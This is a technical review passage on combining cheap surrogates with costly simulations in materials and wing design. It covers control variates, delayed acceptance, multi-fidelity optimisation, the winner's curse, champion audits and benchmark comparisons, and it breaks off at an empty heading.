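Suppose a team takes a random sample of $N$ candidates and does a cheap run on each, then does a costly run on a random $n$ of them. Let $\bar Y_n$ be the costly mean over the subset, $\bar X_n$ the cheap mean over the same subset and $\bar X_N$ the cheap mean over the full sample. The estimate is

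$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_n+\beta\,(\bar X_N-\bar X_n).$$

If the subset happens to contain candidates with unusually low cheap values, the gap in brackets is positive and raises the estimate to compensate. The gap is zero on average, so for any fixed $\beta$ the estimate is unbiased no matter how wrong the cheap source is, although a poor source makes it less precise.

To choose $\beta$, write $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ for the variances of the cheap and costly outputs and $\sigma_{XY}$ for their covariance. Since the subset is part of the full sample, the gap has variance $\sigma_X^2(1/n-1/N)$ and its covariance with $\bar Y_n$ is $-\sigma_{XY}(1/n-1/N)$. Therefore

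$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}+\Big(\frac1n-\frac1N\Big)\big(\beta^2\sigma_X^2-2\beta\,\sigma_{XY}\big).$$

This is smallest at $\beta=\sigma_{XY}/\sigma_X^2$, where it equals

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac nN\Big)r^2\Big].$$

When low-fidelity runs take almost no compute, $N$ can be very large and the bracket approaches $1-r^2$, the same factor as in the two-level model. With a correlation of 0.9, 19 high-fidelity runs then give the same precision as 100 would on their own.

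If a low-fidelity run takes a fraction $w$ of the compute of a high-fidelity run, the best split between the two needs $(\sqrt{1-r^2}+r\sqrt{w})^2$ times as much compute as high-fidelity runs alone to reach the same precision. The table lists this factor for several values of the correlation $r$.

| Correlation | Cheap runs free | Cheap run costs 1/100 | Cheap run costs 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 6% | 21% |
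| 0.9 | 19% | 28% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 61% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 84% | 105% |

At a correlation of 0.5 and a cost of one tenth, the cheap runs cost more than they save.

A good filter can be a poor control variate. In the first section's worked example, stage 1 cut the pool by 89% and kept 90% of the true claims. But the correlation between passing stage 1 and being true is only about 0.26, because most of the claims that pass are false. Using the stage 1 verdict as a control variate would lower the variance of the estimated share of true claims by less than 7%.

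The method also depends on choosing the subset for high-fidelity runs at random. In a cascade, only the promising candidates get these runs, so their average doesn't represent the whole pool. The team also has to estimate $\beta$, and estimating it from the same few high-fidelity runs introduces a small bias. With a random subset and a separate estimate of $\beta$, the same correction can reduce noise when training a generator.

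### Delayed acceptance

A two-stage check can give exactly the same long-run answer as the high-fidelity simulation alone. In 2005, Christen and Fox described this method, which statisticians call *delayed acceptance*. It applies to sampling, where the aim is to visit possibilities with the right frequencies rather than find the best one.

At temperature $T$, an arrangement of atoms with energy $E$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-E/kT}$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A standard way to sample such arrangements is to propose a small random move, calculate the energy change $\Delta E$, and accept the move with probability $\min(1,e^{-\Delta E/kT})$. If the move is rejected, the sampler counts the old arrangement again. If $E$ comes from density functional theory (DFT), every proposed move needs a DFT run, including the many that are rejected.

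Delayed acceptance tests each proposal on the cheap energy first and runs the costly calculation only if the move passes. The two acceptance probabilities are

$$a_1=\min\!\big(1,e^{-\Delta E_L/kT}\big),\qquad a_2=\min\!\big(1,e^{-(\Delta E_H-\Delta E_L)/kT}\big).$$

If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the frequencies are correct when the probability of accepting a move, divided by that of accepting its reverse, is $e^{-\Delta E_H/kT}$. Since $\min(1,u)/\min(1,1/u)=u$ for any positive $u$, the first stage contributes $e^{-\Delta E_L/kT}$ to this ratio and the second contributes $e^{-(\Delta E_H-\Delta E_L)/kT}$. Their product is $e^{-\Delta E_H/kT}$ because $\Delta E_L$ cancels.

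At room temperature, $kT$ is about 26 meV. If the cheap energy rises by 20 meV, the move passes the first stage 46% of the time. If DFT then gives a rise of 40 meV, the move also passes the second stage 46% of the time, so its overall probability is 21%, the same as with DFT alone. If DFT gives no rise, the second stage always accepts the move, but the overall probability stays at 46%, whereas DFT alone would always accept it. The reverse move also has a probability of 46%, so the frequencies are still right. Errors in the cheap energy slow the sampler but don't change its eventual answer.

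The proof requires the cheap stage to give some chance to every arrangement that the costly energy allows. A fixed rule that always rejects certain structures breaks this condition unless the costly energy rules them out too. The main difference from a discarding cascade, where a false rejection is final, is that the sampler can propose the same move again later. The proof also requires the cheap model to stay fixed, since retraining it on the sampler's own results can invalidate the proof. Practitioners usually freeze it after a warm-up period.

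The method is exact only in the long run, and a very poor low-fidelity model can make convergence impractically slow. Moves that pass the first stage still need a high-fidelity run, so most of the method's benefit comes from proposals it can reject with high confidence using the low-fidelity energy.

### When the cheap source makes the search worse

Bayesian optimisation on a limited budget has no such guarantee of exactness. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a combined search saved over one that used only costly runs. Its $R^2$ is the share of the variation in costly results that a straight-line fit to the cheap results explains. The saving is the reduction in the cost of reaching 90% of the costly-only search's improvement, for the better of two selection rules.

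| Search | Cost of a cheap run relative to a costly one | $R^2$ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous materials that separate xenon from krypton | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Molecules by solvation energy | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Molecules by polarisability | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |
| The same polarisability search with a worse cheap source | 0.5 | 0.49 | 7% |

In the last row, the other selection rule scored −1, which Sabanza-Gil and colleagues assign when a search never reaches the target. They recommend a combined search only if a cheap run costs less than about a tenth of a costly one and $R^2$ is above 0.8 (a correlation of about 0.9). *Role of Multifidelity Data in Sequential Active Learning Materials Discovery Campaigns* (2023), a study of electronic band gaps, gives similar advice. It found the greatest benefit when a cheap measurement cost 5% or less of a costly one and the search used about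 five cheap measurements for every costly one.

The saving also depends on when the search stops. On artificial test functions, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues found that combining cheap and costly results lost its advantage when the target was raised from 90% of the costly-only search's improvement to all of it.

*Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (Judge, Mroz and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results. Combining beat a costly-only search on two of four problems, and it won consistently only when the correlation between cheap and costly results was above 0.9 and cheap runs cost 10 to 100 times less. One of the failures was on the same xenon and krypton data. Judge and colleagues set the relative cost of a cheap run there at 0.2, about three times the figure in the table, which may explain part of the difference. Their results are also noisier because they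 averaged over at most five repeats, compared with twenty for Sabanza-Gil and colleagues.

Learned surrogates usually meet the cost condition easily, but the correlation condition is harder to meet, and a team can't know the correlation before doing some costly runs. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) tested a standard method with a cheap source that was unrelated to the function being optimised and cost a fifth as much to query. On average over 100 repeats, the method never caught up with a search that used only the costly source. It kept querying the cheap source at a high rate, and Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it used too much of its budget establishing that the two sources were unrelated. Adding a third source can do similar harm. The 2026 review describes a model of band gaps whose errors grew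 when its developers added a small data set from another kind of DFT.

A low-fidelity source can be useful even when its output correlates weakly with the high-fidelity output. In another example from *Week 6*, the low-fidelity output is $\sin(8\pi x)$ and the high-fidelity output is its square multiplied by $x-\sqrt2$. The low-fidelity output and $x$ together determine the high-fidelity output exactly, but the correlation between the two outputs is only about −0.1, because squaring removes the sign. The two-level model with a constant scale factor fits badly, but replacing that factor with a learned function of the low-fidelity output gives a close fit.

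A bias that varies across the pool is more dangerous, because the model can give a wrong answer with low uncertainty. In the crystal example, a DFT run on a similar crystal moved the estimate from 40 meV to zero and cut its standard deviation from 30 to 18. Suppose the model treats the two crystals as similar, but they belong to chemical families in which the potential errs in opposite directions, and the true DFT value of the first is 90 meV. The estimate is then five standard deviations too low. The potential's result alone would have been closer, and its wider uncertainty would have better reflected the possible error. The standard model is prone to this because it assumes one scale factor and one pattern of discrepancies for the whole pool, as the review points out. A scale factor that varies with $x$ can help, but fitting it takes high-fidelity runs in every region where the bias might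 differ.

As a safeguard, Mikkola and colleagues run a second optimiser alongside the combined one. Its model uses costly results and, where there are none, the combined model's predictions. By default, the program does a costly run on the second optimiser's candidate. It follows the combined search only if the combined model is already nearly certain about the second optimiser's candidate and the combined search's proposal is expected to yield enough information per unit of cost. With the irrelevant source, this method stayed close to the costly-only search, and with a useful source it still converged faster. They prove that, with high probability, the result falls short of the costly-only search by no more than a limit the user can control. The proof assumes that the true functions are smooth draws from a Gaussian process whose covariance the user knows, which is rarely the case for a real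 simulator.

The proof also requires a step that an ordinary combined estimate can omit. If the final candidate has only a predicted value, the program must run the high-fidelity simulation on it before returning it.

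## The case for letting surrogates propose but not certify

Mikkola and colleagues' method ends with a high-fidelity run on the final candidate. Some researchers would make this a general rule, using surrogates to choose which candidates to check but accepting only high-fidelity checks as support for a conclusion, such as that a crystal is stable or that one wing has less drag than another. The main argument for this rule is that a surrogate's prediction tends to be least reliable for the candidate it ranks first.

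### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

Choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both are partly true.

Suppose that 1,000 crystals all lie 50 meV per atom above the convex hull, and a surrogate predicts their energies with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom. The most negative of 1,000 such errors is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations below zero, or 97 meV. The crystal with the lowest predicted energy will therefore appear comfortably stable, at about 47 meV below the hull, even though it is as unstable as the rest.

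A surrogate's error on its top-ranked candidate grows slowly with the size of the pool. For the same surrogate, this error averages 46 meV for the best of 10 crystals, 75 meV for the best of 100 and 146 meV for the best of a million.

The curse is weaker when candidates really do differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, give figures for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 if they are three apart. (The original paper had put the middle figure at only 0.22.) For a large pool, suppose the true values are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ and the errors with standard deviation $e$. The best-looking candidate's value is then overstated by an average of

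$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_N ,$$

where $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 3.24 for 1,000 draws. If the true energies of the 1,000 crystals have a standard deviation of 100 meV, the overstatement falls from 97 meV to 28.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In this example, that means moving every prediction about 8% of the way towards the pool's average, which removes the 28 meV. The adjustment is only as good as the assumed values of $s$ and $e$, and teams usually have little data on the extreme candidates, where it matters most. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a confidence interval for the winner without assuming how the true values are distributed. The interval widens when many candidates are close to the top and approaches an ordinary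 interval when the winner stands out. But it corrects only for random error around each estimate's average. If a surrogate consistently underestimates the energy of some family of crystals, the interval will be wrong by the same amount.

Checking the choice with another surrogate doesn't reliably help either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that 53 of 55 management papers reporting gains from data-driven decisions had estimated those gains with a predictive model. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could do better than random assignment, and the model-based estimates still showed employment gains of about 60%. They also prove that large false gains can remain even if a separate model, trained on separate data, evaluates the decisions, because both models can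 be wrong in the same direction.

### Accurate surrogates can choose badly

In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) developed these concerns into theorems and tests. They call the candidate that a surrogate ranks first in a pool its *champion*, and they define *regret* as the true value of the best candidate in the pool minus the true value of the champion.

Researchers often judge a surrogate by its $R^2$, which here means one minus the ratio of its squared prediction errors to the squared deviations of the true values from their average. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does worse than always predicting the average scores below zero. (The comparisons of cheap and costly sources in the previous section used a version that first fits a straight line, so it can't be negative.)

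A surrogate with an excellent $R^2$ can still rank one of the worst candidates first. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half have a true value of 0. If the surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it predicts 1.1 for one candidate whose true value is 0, its $R^2$ is 0.995, but it ranks that candidate first. A surrogate with a very poor $R^2$ can also rank the best candidate first. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3, its $R^2$ is −7, but it ranks them correctly.

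Ma and Zhao prove that the true value of a surrogate's top choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never misorders two candidates whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If its top choice falls short of the best candidate by more than $\varepsilon$, the surrogate has misordered those two. Conversely, if it misorders any such pair, it will choose the worse candidate from a pool that contains only that pair.

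A surrogate with a consistent bias can therefore rank candidates correctly and still misjudge which ones meet a threshold. In Song and colleagues' search for stiff crystals, overestimates led to false passes, but the ranking would have been perfect if every crystal had been overestimated by the same factor.

### Separating proposals from conclusions

Ma and Zhao divide a search into proposing and certifying. Proposing includes training surrogates, generating candidates and choosing what to check next, and it can use any information, including a surrogate's own predictions. Certifying includes everything the team concludes, such as which candidates to rule out, when to stop and what value to report, and it can use only the results of resource-intensive checks.

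The search procedure calculates a confidence interval for each candidate from that candidate's high-fidelity checks. It rules out a candidate when the top of that candidate's interval is below the bottom of another's, and it certifies the last one remaining. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of them are correct throughout the search, no matter which candidates the procedure checks or when. Since the surrogate affects only the choice of what to check, a bad one can waste high-fidelity checks but can't raise the chance of a false conclusion above $\delta$.

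This guarantee can fail completely if the program records predictions as measurements. Suppose candidate A is worth 0 and candidate B is worth 1, but the surrogate predicts the reverse. In every round, the program adds another "measurement" of 1 for A and 0 for B. The intervals shrink as the records accumulate, and the program eventually certifies A without running any high-fidelity checks.

The proof doesn't apply to the combined estimates in the previous section, and Ma and Zhao allow for calibrated uses like these. But those estimates can be wrong despite high stated confidence when their assumptions fail, while the stricter rule requires no assumptions about the surrogate.

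High-fidelity checks can also have random errors, for instance when a molecular dynamics run is too short to average out fluctuations. Choosing the best of many noisy results brings back the optimizer's curse. Ma and Zhao's intervals allow for this because they cover all candidates at once. A simpler precaution is to take the final value from new runs that were not used in the selection.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the problem in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement,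 but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### Auditing the champion

Checking every champion prevents false conclusions, but a team may want to know before a long search how good the champions are likely to be. Verifying the surrogate's choices one at a time saves nothing. Ma and Zhao prove that confirming a single close comparison takes about as many costly checks as making it without the surrogate. They propose measuring the surrogate over many choices instead, with a *champion audit*. An *audit* is a costly check whose purpose is to measure a cheap stage, whether or not it finds a good candidate. The procedure is as follows:

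1. Fix the surrogate, the generator and the pool size, for example 100 candidates.
2. Draw a pool of that size from the generator.
3. Score the pool with the surrogate and take the champion.
4. Run the costly check on the champion only, and record a failure if the surrogate overestimated it by more than a set tolerance.
5. Repeat with new pools. The share of failures estimates how often the surrogate will fail in use.

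If none of 300 champions fails, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no more than about 1%.

A conventional audit checks random candidates, which can make a surrogate look much safer than it is. If the surrogate overestimates a share $p$ of all candidates, the chance that it overestimates the champion of a pool of $N$ can be as high as

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

In the worst case, one overestimated candidate is enough to cause a failure, because its error lifts it to the top of the pool. With $p$ at 1% and a pool of 100, the chance of failure can reach 63%. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% for that pool size, a random audit would have to show that $p$ is at most about 0.01%, which takes roughly 30,000 checks without a failure. A random audit can also make a surrogate look more dangerous than it is, since overestimating a poor candidate does no harm if it still ranks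 far from the top.

A champion audit can also set a floor on value. In one version, the team checks 120 champions, uses the 12th-lowest true value as the floor, and can then be 95% confident that at most 20% of future champions will fall below it. This holds however bad the surrogate is, because a poor surrogate produces a low floor.

A high floor doesn't show that the surrogate found the best candidate in each pool. To limit regret, the team has to check two candidates per round, the champion and a fresh candidate drawn separately from the generator. Suppose the audit draws its champions from pools of $N-1$, and let $q$ be the chance that the fresh candidate beats the champion by more than $\varepsilon$. Then the chance that regret exceeds $\varepsilon$ in a pool of $N$ is at most $Nq$, because removing any candidate other than the champion leaves the champion unchanged, so each of the others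 can be treated as a fresh candidate compared with the champion of the rest.

This guarantee takes far more checks. For a pool of 100 and a 10% limit on the chance of excessive regret, the team needs 5,990 checks for 95% confidence, even if the fresh candidate never wins. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, no audit design can provide the same guarantee with substantially fewer checks. Their audit can be too strict, because a fresh candidate will sometimes beat even the best of 100 others. In an artificial problem with several nearly equal peaks, the audit could not bring the limit on failures below about 73%, even for a surrogate that predicted every value exactly.

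### Tests on known outcomes

Ma and Zhao tested their ideas on three design problems for which they already knew every true value, so they could compare an audit's verdict with the surrogate's actual performance. The first two problems covered 1,152 settings of a gradient-boosting model and 576 settings of a support-vector classifier, both standard prediction methods. For each setting, they trained the model and measured its performance. The third problem used NAS-Bench-201, a public table of results for 15,625 neural-network architectures.

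The clearest evidence against random audits comes from two linear surrogates that Ma and Zhao built with the same method for the support-vector problem. The surrogates overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, but with pools of 1,000, one had a failure rate of 0% and the other 100%. On the gradient-boosting problem, ten linear surrogates had error rates between 28% and 33% on random candidates. Four of them failed almost every time, five failed less than 1% of the time, and one failed 13% of the time.

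A linear surrogate can predict values far above anything in its training data, and such predictions were an excellent warning sign. In a follow-up test of 60 linear surrogates, the ones that failed were almost always those whose champions had such predictions. The sign didn't help with 60 tree-based surrogates, but only seven of those failed, which is too few to draw a conclusion. A champion audit doesn't require knowing how a particular type of surrogate fails.

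In their largest comparison, Ma and Zhao trained 432 surrogates of six types. They trained half on representative samples and half only on candidates from the worse half of the pool, so the second group had to extrapolate to find good candidates. The table compares $R^2$ with a champion audit of 120 rounds, which counted how often a fresh candidate beat the champion. The figures are rank correlations with regret in pools of 100, where 1 would mean that the measure ranks the surrogates perfectly.

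| Problem | Training data | Champion audit | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosting settings | Representative | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gradient-boosting settings | Worse half | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector settings | Representative | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector settings | Worse half | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Network architectures | Representative | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Network architectures | Worse half | 0.80 | 0.33 |

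A small trial of the surrogate's job unsurprisingly predicts how well it will do the job, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The more important result is that $R^2$ was an unreliable predictor. It worked fairly well for the gradient-boosting settings and badly for the architectures, and a team with only the $R^2$ values could not have known which case it was in.

Value floors showed the same pattern. Ma and Zhao calibrated a floor on 120 random candidates, with a 20% limit on violations. It was about right for other random candidates, but for champions the violation rate ranged from 0% to 99% across 16 test configurations. Floors calibrated by auditing champions, with the same number of checks, had violation rates of at most 15%.

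Another test supports letting surrogates propose settings but not certify results. In a search over the gradient-boosting settings, surrogate proposals reached a target quality after 94 real evaluations, compared with 204 for random proposals. A surrogate trained on the worse half of the pool slowed the search for most of its budget, but the reported values were still sound because they came from real evaluations. When the program accepted that surrogate's predictions without checking them, it reported a score of 0.43 for a setting that actually scored 0.34.

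All of this evidence comes from one preprint, and Ma and Zhao had not released the experiment code or data tables when they posted it. None of the tests used DFT or CFD. The surrogates were simple models trained on at most 400 examples, whereas a machine-learned potential is a large neural network. The theorems don't depend on the type of surrogate, but the measured failure rates and correlations might be quite different in simulations of crystals or wings.

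### How many costly checks the surrogate saves

A team that checks random candidates from its generator needs about 100 checks to find one in the top 1%. Ma and Zhao checked only the architecture that a surrogate scored highest in each pool of 100. About a quarter of these were in the top 1%, so each success took about four checks, a 25-fold reduction.

That figure leaves out 200 evaluations to train the surrogate and 120 to audit it. Including them brings the total to about seven checks per design when the search finds 100 successful designs, a 14-fold reduction. For 25 designs, the reduction is only sixfold, and for fewer than about four, the surrogate isn't worth training. If each check took 30 core-hours, as in the first section's worked example, finding 100 designs would take about 21,000 core-hours instead of 300,000.

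However, random checking is an easy baseline to beat. Bayesian optimisation using only high-fidelity runs also learns from its results, and Ma and Zhao accept that it could close part of the gap.

If the team has to certify the best candidate on a fixed list, and checking one candidate gives no information about the others, then every candidate needs its own high-fidelity check and the saving disappears, however good the surrogate is. This is too pessimistic for materials, because similar crystals have similar energies, but Ma and Zhao leave open how much computation such similarities can save.

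Certifying a winner can also take many more checks when the results are noisy. In a test on 1,152 gradient-boosting settings with noisy evaluations, certifying that a setting was within 5% of the full score range from the best took 480,555 evaluations on average. All ten certificates were correct. A search that recommended a setting without certifying it used 340 evaluations. The certified search needed about 417 evaluations per setting because it had to distinguish settings that were nearly tied. A deterministic calculation such as DFT would need only one run per candidate, but 1,152 runs would still be more than three times the 340 evaluations used without certification.

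A team also has to choose which candidates to use its limited checks on when training the surrogate. On an artificial problem with 12,000 candidates, Ma and Zhao needed 600 training examples to get the regret guarantee when they chose the examples at random. They needed 1,800 when they always picked the candidates with the highest predictions, as many searches do. Checking only near the predicted top provides little information about other regions that might be better. However, the top predictions are the right ones to check when the task is to correct a surrogate with a few large overestimates. In a related test, 50 to 530 corrections at the top of the ranking restored the guarantee, while 6,400 random corrections did not.

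### When an audit lapses

An audit result applies only to the surrogate, generator and pool size that the team tested. Retraining the surrogate can change which candidate it ranks first, so the team has to repeat the audit. The team also has to repeat it after changing the generator, because the champions then come from a different mix of candidates.

Ma and Zhao added weak architectures to the pools to measure how quickly the floors became unreliable. The guarantee allowed 20% of champions to fall below their floors. The worst violation rate was 22% when weak architectures had replaced about a fifth of the original mix, and 27% when they had replaced about two fifths. The rate rose gradually because weak architectures rarely became champions. A new audit of 120 checks restored the guarantee in all 48 cases.

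At 30 core-hours per check, each new audit would take 3,600 core-hours. A team that screens many pools with the same generator can easily justify this, but if the generator changed every few minutes during training, audits would soon use most of the budget. Audits can still help during training by correcting the reward, but Ma and Zhao's guarantees cover only the choice among existing candidates. They do not extend to certifying that an update improves the generator when a surrogate supplies some of the rewards.

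## The case for running the costly simulation throughout the search

Ma and Zhao's rule stops a surrogate from certifying a false conclusion, but the surrogate's rankings still determine which candidates are checked with the costly simulation. A good candidate that ranks low may never be checked. The remaining option is to run the costly simulation on every candidate the search considers, without a surrogate.

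The main argument for scoring every candidate with the full simulation, such as DFT or CFD, is that no candidate can look good merely because a surrogate overestimated it (the optimizer's curse). The search also needs no training data for a surrogate, so it can start in a region that nobody has simulated, and there is no surrogate to audit again when the mix of candidates changes.

A search that runs the full simulation on every candidate is limited by how few candidates it can consider. In the first section's worked example, the cascade used 37,630 core-hours, enough for about 1,250 full simulations at 30 core-hours each. With 1% of claims true, 1,250 random claims would include about 13 true ones, whereas the cascade confirmed 720. A search that relies on full simulations alone therefore has to learn a lot from each result.

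### Training on rewards from DFT

*CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents a software environment for testing this approach on crystals. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The *policy* is the program's learned way of choosing, which here amounts to a probability distribution over crystals.

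The policy chooses only the elements. Each attempt starts from one of seven cubic crystals taken from the Materials Project, a public database, with the elements removed from its 4 to 8 atomic sites. The shape of the repeating cell and the positions of the atoms stay fixed while the policy fills the sites one at a time. The shorter of the two element lists that the team tested has 18 elements, which gives about 11 billion ways to fill eight sites, including some that are equivalent by symmetry.

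A DFT program then evaluates the finished crystal, and the reward depends on how close the result is to a target. One of the three properties is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in the crystal cannot have, which largely determines whether it is a metal, a semiconductor or an insulator. If $p$ is the calculated gap and $\hat p$ the target, both in electronvolts (eV), the reward is

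$$r=\begin{cases}e^{-(p-\hat p)^2} & \text{if the calculation succeeds,}\\ -1 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

Density has a similar formula. The reward for bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, is minus the relative distance from the target, so a crystal with half the target value earns −0.5. A failed calculation earns −5.

| Property | Easier target | Harder target | Time per reward | Failed calculations |
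|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 3 g/cm³ | 5 g/cm³ | about 20 seconds | at most 0.01% |
| Bulk modulus | 300 gigapascals | 500 gigapascals | about 130 seconds | at most 0.1% |
| Band gap | 1.12 eV | 2 eV | about 20 seconds | over 20% |

These times are very short for DFT, mainly because the crystals are small and the program skips full relaxation. The bulk modulus takes longest because it needs several calculations at slightly different volumes. Even so, calculating 10,000 rewards one after another takes more than two days for density and about 15 days for the bulk modulus.

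Govindarajan and colleagues tested four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, running each five times per setting. In the easiest setting, which had a single crystal structure and the easier targets, three of the four generally got close to the density and bulk modulus targets. The fourth, soft actor-critic, did not learn in any setting.

The band gap was much harder. The algorithm proximal policy optimization learned to avoid failed calculations but then settled on crystals with no band gap. The reward formula helps explain this. With a target of 1.12 eV, the reward is −1 for a failure, 0.29 for a gap of zero and 1 for a perfect match, so most of the available improvement comes from avoiding failures. With a target of 2 eV, increasing the gap from zero to 0.5 eV raises the reward only from 0.02 to 0.11, which gives the algorithm little indication that it is getting closer. Two algorithms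 that explored more, deep Q-networks and a variant called Rainbow, received high rewards for the 1.12 eV target on some structures.

In the most demanding test, Govindarajan and colleagues trained each policy on five structures with the harder targets and tested it on the remaining two. The policies reached the density target but did poorly on the other two properties, and many of the final DFT calculations failed. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model on DFT rewards. With a single structure, it came close to the density target within a few hundred attempts. With five, it did not improve after 10,000 attempts, although deep Q-networks and Rainbow learned that task with much smaller neural networks.

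These results show that training directly on DFT is practical for small crystals with fixed geometry. The team did not train comparable policies on a surrogate, so the results don't show that DFT rewards work better.

Using DFT also did not prevent the policies from finding crystals that met the target but were poor in other ways. Govindarajan and colleagues calculated formation energies for about 1,000 of the generated crystals. Many were positive, meaning the crystal has more energy than its separate elements and would tend to break down into them. The reward did not account for stability. They suggest relaxing the crystals with machine-learned potentials during training as a next step, which would bring a surrogate back into the search.

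DFT also has errors, and a search that uses it directly can exploit them. Common forms of DFT underestimate band gaps, for example, so a crystal that appears to match a target of 1.12 eV may have a larger gap.

### Whether screening has to come first

In *Scaling Science*, a position paper about networks of automated laboratories, Ding (2026) argues that computational screening should not be a mandatory first step. The costly check in these networks is a physical experiment, so DFT and CFD would be among the cheap stages. Ding accepts that these stages often save money, but points out that a false rejection can permanently keep a valuable candidate out of the laboratory. Where computation can't reliably predict the property, another round of screening may save nothing. Ding cites work by Mikkola and colleagues in which an irrelevant cheap source slowed the search.

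Ding also describes how one false rejection could affect a search long afterwards. If a system records a low simulated score as a failure, and language models read that record whenever they propose new candidates, they may avoid that candidate every time, even though nobody has tested it. In fields where computational methods are still immature, Ding would by default keep such scores out of the long-term record unless they influenced a decision. The system should store those that did with the version of the model that produced them. The paper reports no experiments, so how often this happens and how much it matters are unknown.

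The proposal still allows methods that need little compute. Ding wants the system to choose the evaluation method together with the candidate, as the combined search by McDonald and colleagues did when it chose between docking and laboratory measurements. Chemists can optimise a reaction using measured yields alone if they have no good simulation of it. Designers of photonic devices, which guide light on a chip, can do most of their optimisation in simulation because suitable electromagnetic models exist. On this view, whether to skip the low-compute stage depends on how well it predicts the property in question.

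### A test on wing design

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with and without a surrogate on the same problem, designing a wing with a high lift-to-drag ratio at a required lift. The 38 design variables cover the wing's outline and the profile of its cross-section. The benchmark has three versions, with low, nominal and high load, and scores each wing by the geometric mean of its lift-to-drag ratios at three speeds, from 79% to 85% of the speed of sound.

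CFD took an average of 30.4 core-hours per timed record, while a surrogate called AeroTransformer estimated the CFD score in about a second. Yang and colleagues ran ten searches for each method and load. Each search could use 32 CFD runs, and searches with the surrogate could also make up to 4,096 predictions. Each search ended by recommending one wing. The researchers counted the recommended wings with valid CFD scores and averaged those scores.

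The CFD-only method was Bayesian optimisation with a program called SMAC3. It ran CFD on eight wings spread across the design space, then used a Gaussian process to choose the other 24. The other methods combined the surrogate with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates a batch of designs, keeps what worked and generates the next batch from it. They differed in what the CFD results could change:

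- **Fixed shortlist.** The algorithm made all 4,096 predictions first and kept the best 64 wings. CFD results could change the order in which the search tested them, but could not add new ones.
- **Redirected search.** The algorithm made 128 predictions, ran CFD on one wing, and used the result to decide where to look next. It repeated this 32 times.

The table shows how many of ten searches recommended a valid wing, followed by the mean lift-to-drag ratio of those wings. CMA-ES and differential evolution are evolutionary algorithms.

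| Method | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFD only | 9 (10.56) | 7 (17.00) | 6 (12.82) |
| Fixed shortlist, CMA-ES | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| Redirected search, CMA-ES | 6 (16.76) | 10 (33.04) | 10 (31.64) |
| Redirected search, differential evolution | 10 (17.52) | 10 (31.09) | 10 (27.05) |

The fixed shortlist's results show why someone might want to avoid surrogates. At low load, none of its 320 CFD runs returned a score. Re-ranking didn't help at any load, since testing the shortlist in its original order produced the same number of valid wings. The CFD-only search got a score from 36% of its runs at low load, the highest share of any of these methods. At every load, more CFD-only searches than shortlist searches ended with a valid wing.

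CFD-only search found much worse wings than the redirected searches did. At nominal load, its wings had a mean lift-to-drag ratio about half that of the redirected CMA-ES search, or nearly twice the drag for the same lift. The 95% intervals for the two means are 13.8 to 20.1 and 32.7 to 33.4, so ten searches are enough to establish a large difference. At low load, CFD-only search produced nine valid wings to CMA-ES's six, but ten searches are too few to establish that it is more reliable, and differential evolution did better than both, with ten.

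Yang and colleagues suggest that the CFD-only search had too little information. Many of its runs failed, so each search had on average about 11 scores at low load, nine at nominal load and five at high load, which is very few for a 38-dimensional space. Redirected CMA-ES had found a valid wing in all ten nominal-load searches after only four CFD runs each, with a mean ratio of 28.73.

The surrogate helped only when CFD results could change which wings the algorithm proposed. Averaged over the three loads, the redirected CMA-ES search recommended a valid wing 57 percentage points more often than the fixed shortlist did (95% interval 37 to 77 points). The team calls this pooled comparison exploratory because it had originally planned to treat high load separately.

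### How fair the comparison was to CFD-only search

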